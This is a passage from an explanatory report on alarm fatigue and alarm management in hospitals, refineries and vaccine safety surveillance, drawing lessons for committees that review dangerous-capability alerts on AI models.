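A larger study by the same group did make adjustments. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Other things did:

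- Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, and those with more than two took 10.6.
- They took 1.2 minutes for an alarm signalling a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 for other alarms.
- If the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, they took 5.5 minutes rather than 10.7.
- They took 11.7 minutes if family members were in the room and 6.3 if not.

Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced ones in 8.8. The difference could come from desensitization over a career or from better judgement about which alarms can wait. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the group worked, favours the second explanation because nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. It also reports that nurses became a little slower with each hour of a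 shift, which sounds like ordinary tiredness.

Nurses' fast responses to actionable alarms are good evidence that they can tell which alarms matter, though there were only 50 such alarms, and an average can hide one disastrous delay. The evidence may also be slightly circular. In the 2015 study, an alarm usually counted as actionable because it led to an intervention or a consultation. If the later study used the same rule, an episode that passed before a slow nurse arrived might have counted as non-actionable, even though a faster nurse would have intervened. The later study also covered only one inpatient medical unit, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2015 result from intensive care.

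In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses who thought aloud as alarms sounded. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a patient's room, most often because the context was reassuring, for example when the medical team was already with the patient. They judged intervention necessary in only 14 of the 207 responses the observers recorded.

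These reasons are sensible, but a nurse with alarm fatigue might give the same ones. The researchers could not establish which alarms were accurate, so they could not check whether the nurses were right. Thinking aloud may also have made the nurses more deliberate than usual.

Research on adults has found similar but smaller effects. Paine, Goel and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2015 for *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* and found only two studies that related alarm load to nurses' response times. One was Bonafide's first study. In the other, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They were no slower for patients with more false alarms, so the total number of alarms mattered more than the number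 of false ones.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, two of which had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and every 128 additional alarms an hour added one second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five additional alarms an hour added one second. These times measure how quickly staff confirmed alarms, not how quickly they treated patients, but staff under a very heavy load seem to have kept confirming urgent alarms quickly while letting the others wait.

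These studies support a modest version of the alarm fatigue hypothesis. Nurses often respond more slowly when they face many alarms, but workload and reasonable prioritizing probably explain much of the delay. The danger is that a real emergency will look like the alarms a nurse has learned to leave unanswered, and studies with a few dozen actionable alarms are too small to measure how often that happens.

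### Doctors and medication alerts

Doctors who prescribe electronically get a different kind of alarm when software warns them that two drugs interact or that the patient has an allergy. They can change the prescription or override the alert. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues put the share of alerts overridden at 49% to 96%, and the share has stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts, often without recording a reason.

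Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The override rate doesn't measure how many overrides were appropriate. These practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the rest, far more than in the two hospital studies.

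The best evidence on repetition comes from Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

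Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

The first of these effects is large enough to cancel out the benefit of an added reminder. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, and at 20% acceptance would act on about 0.64 of them. With one more reminder, acceptance would drop to 14%, and the clinician would act on about 0.59. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance. The study compared different clinicians, so part of the gap may reflect patients with more complicated illnesses, although the analysis adjusted for that.

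Ancker and colleagues also tested directly for desensitization. They followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance over time, which counts against the idea that people simply tire of an alert. In an earlier study, however, the response rate to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps doctors keep responding to reminders that help the patient in front of them, which recruitment requests seldom do.

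The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders in Ancker's study usually appeared at that moment, so better timing might have raised acceptance without reducing their number.

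### Cutting alarms without missing emergencies

The safest alarms to remove are those that never lead to treatment. After Drew's study, the hospital silenced the alarm for a slow, well-tolerated heart rhythm that needs no treatment under clinical guidelines. The alarm had sounded 4,361 times during the month studied. Of those alarms, 95% were false, and none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

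Loosening an alarm limit is riskier when the condition it detects does need treatment. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in a recovery unit for surgical patients, in which lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. The patients with the lower limit also had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. The most likely reason is that many of the alarms that looked unnecessary were early rather than false, and had given staff time to act before the level fell further.

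Delaying an alarm can be better than loosening its limit, because most alarms stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. But the right delay depends on the danger. If monitors in Drew's study had waited 10 seconds before sounding for ventricular tachycardia, they would have dropped 85% of the true alarms, none of them for an episode long enough to need treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed a few more, but would also have delayed the alarm by half a minute in all 12 emergencies.

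Replacing the sticky electrodes on a patient's chest every day is a popular remedy for false alarms, since dry electrodes give poor signals. HealthExec's *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms* describes a bone marrow transplant unit in Cincinnati that combined daily replacement with age-appropriate limits and a daily review of each patient's settings. The median number of alarms per patient per day dropped from 180 to 40 within a year. Paine and colleagues note that the unit reported no missed emergencies. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the electrodes, but Drew's finding that only 9% of false alarms involved a poor signal suggests they may not have contributed much.

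The largest recent reduction in alarms came from reprogramming the monitors. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes changes to the alarm logic in a cardiac unit and an intensive care unit at a children's hospital in California. The monitors had sounded whenever a reading crossed a fixed limit. The team made the blood-oxygen alarm depend on the circumstances and on how long the abnormal reading lasted, and adjusted the limits for breathing rate and extra heartbeats.

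Alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit. Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a summary by a company that sells monitors, reports a 74% reduction two years later. Nurses said they could respond better. Families reported no improvement in sleep, which suggests that people weren't just praising the project. Emergency calls, urgent transfers and resuscitations did not increase in either unit.

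This is encouraging, but it was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and the harms in question are rare. The team counted alarms over about 2,000 patient-days in each period. Even if a unit saw no harmful misses in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per 670 patient-days at the 95% confidence level. According to an earlier poster by Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, the team compared emergencies over a full year before and after the change. The longer period helps, but a year at one hospital could still fail to reveal a small increase in deaths.

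Other recent work has the same gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of hospital programmes, describes one that widened heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% and had 43% fewer non-actionable alarms, with no reported loss of safety. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, used a control group, which few such studies have, but mainly measured nurses' performance and fatigue rather than patient outcomes. For medication alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for serious overrides and using machine learning to suppress alerts had each proved feasible at single sites. Hospitals can clearly remove a large share of their alarms, but there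 is only limited, though reassuring, evidence that they can do so without harming anyone.

### From the bedside to a safety committee

A committee that reviews capability alarms under an AI developer's framework works in very different conditions from nurses and doctors. The figures below for nurses and doctors come from Drew's and Ancker's studies, and those for the committee come from the earlier example of four models a year.

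| | Nurse at the bedside | Doctor prescribing | Committee assessing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 187 audible per bed per day | About 1,000 drug alerts a year | About five false alarms a year |
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Seconds | Days or weeks |
| Way to check | Look at the patient | Read the record or ask the patient | Run more tests |
| Cost of responding | A walk to the room | A change to a planned prescription | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release |
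| When the answer comes | Usually within minutes | Days or months later, if ever | Possibly never |

The effects of constant noise don't transfer to a committee that receives an alarm every ten weeks, so hospital response times are almost useless for predicting how long its tenth investigation will take.

The committee's position is closer to the prescribing doctor's than to the nurse's. Both the committee and the doctor already have a plan when the alarm goes off, and responding means changing it. A nurse who checks a patient unnecessarily loses a minute, whereas a developer that responds to a false alarm may lose weeks of sales. This gives the committee a reason other than fatigue to override alarms, and reducing the number of alarms would not remove it.

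Ancker's results on repetition may apply despite the difference in scale, because they concern how many alerts arrive together and how many are repeats, not how many arrive per hour. Correlated indicators can raise half a dozen alarms about one model, and Google DeepMind's cyber alert went off for four models in a row. A committee could easily give the fifth such alert less thought. But the effect should be weaker, because a committee has much more time than a doctor between patients.

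A nurse who ignores an alarm because doctors are in the room is relying on current information about the same patient. A committee that dismisses an alarm is often relying on the fact that experts cleared the previous model, which is like judging one patient by another who was probably less ill. The committee can use context as nurses do only if that context concerns the model under review, such as that model's failure on a harder test.

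Hospitals' experience with obsolete and badly fitted alarms applies well to dangerous-capability indicators. One patient produced almost half of the alarms that Drew's team reviewed, and hospitals kept the alarm for extra heartbeats for decades after doctors stopped acting on it. Similarly, a developer whose alarms come mostly from one old test of textbook knowledge would do better to fix or retire that test than to loosen all its alert thresholds.

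Delaying alarms worked well for hospital monitors but can do less for dangerous-capability tests. Blood oxygen often recovers within 30 seconds, but a model that can write a working cyberattack today will still be able to do so tomorrow. Retesting can remove only the alarms that were due to chance. The oxygen trial also shows the risk a developer would take by raising an alert threshold just because early alarms seemed unnecessary.

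Hospitals can also count emergencies to check roughly whether they have cut alarms too far. Yang's team had about 2,000 patient-days to examine after four weeks, while a developer that releases four models a year would need 500 years to assess that many models.

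## What process plants learned about managing alarms

Serious accidents at refineries and chemical plants are too rare for engineers to tell from accident counts whether they have removed too many alarms. They rely on written rules about which conditions should trigger an alarm, how many alarms one person should face, and when somebody may silence one. Many of these rules came from accidents in which operators had plenty of alarms but still didn't know what was wrong. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

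### Milford Haven and Pryor Trust

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists several failings. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it open, and the control-room screens gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators missed the essential fact that liquid was still flowing into a vessel it could not leave by the normal route.

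HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that the two operators had faced a barrage of alarms for the whole five hours. In the last eleven minutes, 275 alarms went off, or one every 2.4 seconds. In later simulator tests, experienced operators needed an average of at least 19 seconds per alarm. At that speed, two people would have needed almost 44 minutes to handle 275 alarms.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three recommendations that HSE made in 1997. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and should have no more alarms than they can effectively monitor. The third, that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm, goes furthest because it requires some other protection if nobody responds. HSE-commissioned research published in 1998 found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread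 in industry.

At Pryor Trust, a gas well in Oklahoma, the crew had the opposite problem, because somebody had turned the alarms off. Gas entered the well on 22 January 2018, blew out and caught fire, killing five workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) gives its account in CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019). Data from the rig show that a driller turned off the whole alarm system at 6:30 the evening before. It stayed off for the 14 hours until the blowout, except for 20 seconds when the next driller turned it on and off again. (The company that supplied the data warned that it had never compiled such a record before and could not vouch for its accuracy.)

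Gas entering a well pushes drilling mud out at the top, so the volume in the surface tanks rises. The drillers apparently missed three such rises, of 14, 31 and finally 119 barrels. But mud volumes also change when a crew pulls pipe out of the well or moves mud between tanks, and the drilling contractor had not worked out separate alarm limits for those operations. CSB found that most of the alarms the system would have given during those hours had nothing to do with the gas, so switching the alarm system back on would probably not have warned the drillers.

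According to the report, nobody knows why the drillers turned the alarms off. Yet when CSB announced the report, it gave "nuisance" alarms as the likely reason. That is plausible, but no driller's explanation supports it.

Other safeguards failed too. Company policy required nine flow checks, in which the crew stops pumping to see whether the well is still flowing, and the crew may have done one. Since March 2017 the rig had held 76 drills for gas entering the well, but the driller had run 59% of them and so knew those were coming. We can't tell from either accident what a good alarm system alone would have achieved.

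### The standards and their numbers

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems based largely on the HSE-commissioned research, in 1999. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. IEC 62682, which is based on ISA-18.2, was published in 2014, and Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* describes it as the first international standard for alarm management.

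ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an indication to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that calls for no response is therefore not an alarm, however interesting it is. EEMUA has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so that such messages have somewhere else to go. (Under this definition, a high score in an AI assessment that merely starts a discussion would be an alert.)

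The standards also treat alarm management as a life cycle. A company first writes an "alarm philosophy", which sets out what counts as an alarm and who is responsible for the system. Engineers then identify possible alarms and rationalize them by justifying, ranking or removing each one. They then design and install the alarms, operate and maintain them, and measure how they perform. They use these measurements in the next round of rationalization. Audits check the whole process, and any change needs formal approval. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, warns that any alarm system will deteriorate without this continuing work.

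The main performance targets apply to one operator's console:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| New alarms in normal operation | 1 to 2 per ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Under 1% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | No more than 1% to 5% |
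| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods need their own target because an average can hide them. In one example from *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016), a console averaged 16.5 alarms an hour over a month, not far above the usual limit of 12. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the month but produced more than half of the alarms.

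These targets have a weaker basis than their wide use suggests. VanCamp, a voting member of one of the standards committees, acknowledges that they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on those committees. The rate of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the idea that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) reports that some experienced engineers thought EEMUA's targets unrealistic. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that a survey of 37 consoles then found a median of 1.77 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and a mean of 2.3. An earlier HSE study had found five alarms per ten minutes.

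The same article describes experiments at Louisiana State University that tested how many alarms people could handle. Students using a simulated pipeline responded equally fast to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly to 20. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 26 seconds each, a person can handle about 23 alarms in ten minutes, which is why the researchers saw a queue build up at the rate of 30.

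The research has led to different recommendations. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, an article on the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. In Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*, David Strobhar, a founder of the consortium that commissioned the experiments, calls that rate, ten alarms in ten minutes, "very conservative" and suggests that 20 to 25 might be workable with better operators and displays. The higher figure is probably an upper limit, because the participants had little to do except handle alarms. The experiments also lasted an hour at most, so they measured how much work people can do and could not detect fatigue that develops over months.

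The 80/15/5 split also rests mostly on convention, but its purpose is to show operators which ones can wait when alarms arrive too fast. The professionals in the experiment used priorities this way, keeping up their speed on high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest. This approach stops working if a plant ranks half its alarms as high priority.

None of the targets measures whether an alarm is true. A console that gave one false alarm every ten minutes would meet the target for normal operation, and so would a console that gave no alarm in any emergency.

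### Rationalizing one alarm

Suppose a tank of flammable liquid has an alarm that sounds when the level gets too high. A team of operators and engineers has to decide whether to keep the alarm and, if so, what its limit should be. According to the consultancy exida, such a team documents each alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action, time to respond, priority and limit.

The team first asks what could raise the level. The outlet pump might stop while liquid keeps flowing in, and the tank would overflow if nobody acted. The operator can prevent this by having somebody close the inlet valve, so the alarm has a required action. If the operator could do nothing useful, the team would remove the alarm and perhaps keep the reading in a log.

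They then look for duplicates. A single pump failure often sets off separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, all requiring the same response. Here the level alarm is worth keeping because it also detects overfilling from other causes, such as a blocked outlet.

The alarm limit must leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose the tank overflows at 10 metres and the level rises 5 centimetres a minute when the pump stops. If the operator needs 20 minutes, including some spare time, to diagnose the problem and send somebody to the valve, the alarm must sound at 9 metres or lower. But if routine filling takes the level to 9.2 metres, the alarm will sound during every fill.

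Raising the limit to 9.5 metres would end these false alarms but leave the operator only ten minutes to respond, which is less than they need. It would be safer to fill the tank less, or to fit a valve that the operator can close from the control room. If the valve cut the time needed to eight minutes, the limit could safely rise to 9.6 metres, and the plant would have fewer false alarms.

An alarm's priority usually depends on how severe the consequence would be and how much time there is to respond. VanCamp advises teams to consider the direct consequence, such as an overflow, rather than the worst disaster that could follow if every other protection also failed. Otherwise nearly every alarm gets top priority. The team then records its reasons, so that anyone who later wants to change the alarm limit has to address them.

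This process depends on people's judgement of which alarms are useful, and they often disagree. For *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) asked qualified operators to rate alarms in a realistic simulator, using a questionnaire that EEMUA recommends. They could say that an alarm required action, required a check, was worth noting, was of little use or was a nuisance. In one exercise, all 13 operators chose the same category for only one of 28 alarms. Eleven said another alarm required action, while one called it a nuisance. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the operators' agreement was 0.18 in this exercise and 0.20 in a second. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. The questionnaire's original developers called its scoring weights "fairly arbitrary", but that warning had disappeared by the time the questionnaire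 became accepted practice.

Atkinson also criticises safety studies that assume, often without real evidence, that an operator will fail to respond properly to an alarm only one time in ten. If a plant uses that assumption to decide how much other protection the tank needs, rationalizing the alarm can make the plant look safer than it is.

A control system may have thousands of alarms, so reviewing them all takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also suggests testing proposed changes on records from the past month or year to see how many alarms would have remained. Engineers would be wise to test them on records of past emergencies too, because records from a month without emergencies can't show whether a change would have removed an important warning.

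### Ways to quiet an alarm, and what they can hide

Once a team has decided to keep an alarm, several techniques can stop it from sounding unnecessarily. One is to add a deadband, which is a gap between the reading that sets off the alarm and the reading that clears it. Without a deadband, a temperature hovering around a limit of 100°C could set off the alarm several times a minute, which engineers call chattering. With a deadband of two degrees, the alarm clears only when the temperature falls to 98°C. But if the deadband is 20 degrees and the normal temperature is 85°C, the alarm never clears, so the next dangerous rise produces no new alarm.

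A time delay also prevents chattering, because the alarm sounds only if a reading stays past its limit for a set period. This filters out brief disturbances, such as those caused by starting a pump. As with heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals, the safe delay depends on how fast the danger develops, and a 30-second delay would hardly matter for the tank. A delay can also conceal a fault that shows up as a series of spikes, each shorter than the delay.

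Grouping combines alarms that have a common cause. After a pump fails, the operator might see one message about the pump, with the flow and pressure alarms listed beneath it. Some systems show which alarm came first, which helps the operator find the cause. Grouping reduces alarm floods, but an unrelated fault can go unnoticed if its alarm is put in a group that the operator thinks is already explained.

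State-based suppression turns off alarms that the current operation makes irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is deliberately off. For Pryor Trust, CSB suggested disabling the alarms on the mud pits while the crew was using a different tank, and the flow alarm while that tank's pumps were running. This could have removed many useless alarms and given the drillers less reason to turn off all the alarms. CSB (2025) later praised new guidance from the International Association of Drilling Contractors that covers state-based alarms.

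Suppressing alarms by state is dangerous if the system has the state wrong. The final, 119-barrel rise at Pryor Trust was in the mud pits. If a crew had gone back to using the pits without changing the setting, the suggested rule would have silenced the alarm they needed. A faulty sensor can cause the same mistake. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and any suppression rule that used that reading would also have been wrong.

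Shelving lets an operator temporarily silence one alarm, for example because a faulty sensor keeps setting it off during the night. The alarm comes back when a time limit expires, so it won't stay off just because someone forgot about it. Until then, though, it won't sound for a real event either, and operators may get into the habit of shelving the same alarm every shift. When the limit expires, an operator has to decide again whether to silence the alarm, but may do so without thinking. The second driller at Pryor Trust had a chance to reconsider and turned the alarms off again within 20 seconds.

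Standing alarms, like Google DeepMind's repeated cyber alert, stay on for as long as the condition lasts. Engineers call them stale after about 24 hours. Many come from idle equipment or unfinished repairs. They make new alarms on the list harder to spot, and they don't show whether the condition is getting worse. The best remedy is to repair the fault, or to move the alarm to a maintenance list if no operator can act on it.

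Suppressing a stale alarm removes it from the list and improves the plant's score without correcting anything, so VanCamp recommends reviewing suppressed alarms together with stale ones. Stale alarms are also easy to undercount, because a monthly report based on start and end times can miss an alarm that started before the month began and never cleared. That alarm may be the one that most needs attention.

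### Whether fewer alarms made plants safer

These techniques can greatly reduce the number of alarms. VanCamp notes that in many control systems, ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of the alarms an operator sees. VanCamp markets alarm-management products for Emerson, which supplies control systems, but the pattern is believable because hospital monitors show something similar. A plant that silenced those ten sources could truthfully report a reduction of about 80%, whether its engineers had repaired ten faulty sensors or suppressed ten useful warnings.

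A better test is how well operators do their jobs. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes an experiment in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a simulated compressor failure. In each exercise, they had to discover that a valve shown as closed on their screens was open. They received about 250 alarms with the ordinary alarm system and about five with state-based alarms.

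The operators found the work much less demanding with five alarms, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. The researchers totalled the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so there is no evidence that the shorter list helped operators find it sooner. With only 11 operators, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A separate tool that automated most of the operators' routine steps reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned.

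The article concludes that response time, workload and burning fell by 35–70%, but that range combines the effects of better alarms and automation, so a manager who read only the last paragraph could easily credit the better alarms with reductions that came from automation. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), also tested ordinary rationalization without state-based suppression, a condition the article omits.

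*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, reviews a 1989 study in which a new display and suppression logic reduced alarms by 80%, but operators took more actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The study suggested that this might reflect better diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues suspect that suppression had removed information the operators were using, since even an alarm that needs no action can help them follow what a plant is doing. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* likewise advises companies to consider more than the number of alarms.

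Stanton and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of many irrelevant alarms from the effect of alarms arriving quickly. They asked 45 people to pick out target messages from a scrolling list. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds. People did worse at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the share of targets made no significant difference.

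This seems to contradict the research on crying wolf, in which unreliable alarms slowed people's responses, but participants in this study had to classify every message, so they couldn't start ignoring the list. The shares were also all low, and each combination of share and speed had only five participants. The result is evidence that people can sort a slow stream of mostly irrelevant messages when they have to, but it is weaker evidence that a plant can leave its false alarms alone.

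None of these studies measured accidents, and doing so would be very difficult. Suppose poor alarms contribute to one serious accident per plant every 100 years, and better alarms would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,000 years of plant operation with each kind of alarm system, such as 500 plants of each kind followed for ten years. They would also have to allow for differences in management, since a company that rationalizes its alarms probably maintains its valves better too.

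## What vaccine and bioweapon surveillance show about rare alarms

Two American surveillance programmes are more like an AI developer's safety panel than the alarms that a nurse or plant operator may hear dozens of times in a shift. The Vaccine Safety Datalink looks for harmful side effects of new vaccines, and BioWatch samples city air for biological weapons. Both watch many indicators for rare events, experts review each alarm, and a full response is expensive. Most of their alarms have been false, but only BioWatch seems to have lost officials' confidence as a result.

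### Testing new vaccines every week

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, started the Datalink in 1990 with four health organisations that could link their members' vaccinations to later diagnoses. It now has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records, according to HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink*. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine that could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction, but more than 500,000 infants had already received it. The Datalink moved to near-real-time monitoring as a result, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), an account by one of the Datalink's developers.

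Since 2005, the Datalink's researchers have run rapid cycle analysis. Each week the sites send counts of vaccinations and of a few chosen outcomes, such as seizures. The researchers compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number they would expect if the vaccine added no risk. A large enough difference is a signal, their word for an alarm.

Vaccine safety monitors limit false alarms first by choosing outcomes carefully. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes four criteria: an outcome should be clearly defined, serious, already seen in voluntary reports, and plausible as an effect of the vaccine. Dizziness is not clearly defined, and pilot work had suggested that such vague outcomes would produce false signals.

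### How maxSPRT allows for repeated looks

Each weekly test is another chance for a false alarm. The Datalink's first method, a sequential test from the 1940s, accounted for this but required researchers to specify in advance the size of the increase in risk they were looking for. Davis describes how this choice could reverse the result. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase would give a signal, while a test for a doubling would favour the conclusion that there was no increase.

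The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, removes that choice by using whichever increase in risk best fits the data. If researchers observe c cases and expected μ, and c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

This statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed count's probability under the best-fitting increase to its probability under no increase. It is zero if c is no larger than μ.

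Lieu and colleagues give an example from a new meningitis vaccine. After 12 weeks, one vaccinated person had developed a low platelet count, compared with an expected 0.083 cases. The statistic was 1.58, below the 2.86 needed for a signal. A second case that week would have raised it to 4.45. No more cases appeared that year, while the expected number rose to 0.253, so the statistic fell to 0.63 by week 52.

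Researchers set the boundary so that a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of ever crossing it during the surveillance period. A longer period allows more looks at the data, so it needs a higher boundary. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a boundary of 2.85 when researchers expect one case over the full period, 3.95 for 100 cases and 4.32 for 1,000. A single look at a large number of cases would need only about 1.35. These boundaries are on a logarithmic scale. To reach them, the data must favour an increased risk by about 17 to 1 when researchers expect one case and 52 to 1 when they expect 100, compared with about 4 to 1 for the single look.

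A single case can still trigger a signal. Lieu (2010), in *Data Needs for Signal Refinement*, reports that one case of appendicitis after 25 doses of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine crossed the boundary because only 0.009 cases were expected. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend requiring a minimum of about three to six cases. This rules out very early alarms, so the boundary can be lower later on. When 20 cases are expected and the vaccine doubles the risk, requiring three cases raises power from 92% to 94% and slightly shortens the average wait for a signal, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

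The test has little power to detect increases in the rarest outcomes. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, Lieu and colleagues planned to monitor the meningitis vaccine until the expected number of cases reached one. According to Kulldorff and Silva's figures, a test of that length has a 19% chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 38% chance of detecting a tripled one. After 106 weeks there had been no cases, but the researchers had expected only 0.18, so the result could rule out only increases of about 17-fold or more. Davis says the early absence of a signal reassured federal agencies and helped vaccination continue, though a firm answer required a much larger study.

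### Ten signals, one of them true

*Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Nine of the ten signals were false. The resulting precision of 10% is slightly below the lowest estimate for the AI alarms described earlier.

Chance explains only part of this. Lieu's slides give a total of 30 vaccine-outcome pairs. If each had a 5% chance of a false signal, the researchers should have expected about 1.5 false signals, so the three they attributed to chance are not surprising. The other six came from miscoded diagnoses, poor estimates of the expected number of cases, and differences in age or changes over time that had nothing to do with the vaccine. The sequential boundary does not protect against these errors, however strictly researchers set it.

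After a signal, the Datalink recommends checking the data and programs first; then patterns by age, site and timing; then other comparison groups; then medical charts; and finally other data or new studies. Most of the early checks use data the researchers already have. The examples below are all from Lieu's slides.

| Check | False signal | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of cases | Low platelet counts after the MMRV vaccine | The normal rate after an older measles vaccine was twice the rate they had used |
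| Pattern by site | Loss of coordination after MMRV | One site had three times the expected cases, and 20 of the 21 charts reviewed there were miscoded |
| Another comparison group | Gut bleeding after a rotavirus vaccine | Infants visiting for other vaccines in the same period had a similar risk |
| Medical charts | Guillain-Barré syndrome after the meningitis vaccine | Charts confirmed none of the five recorded cases |
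| More data | Appendicitis after the HPV vaccine | The total reached 19 cases, with 16.4 expected |

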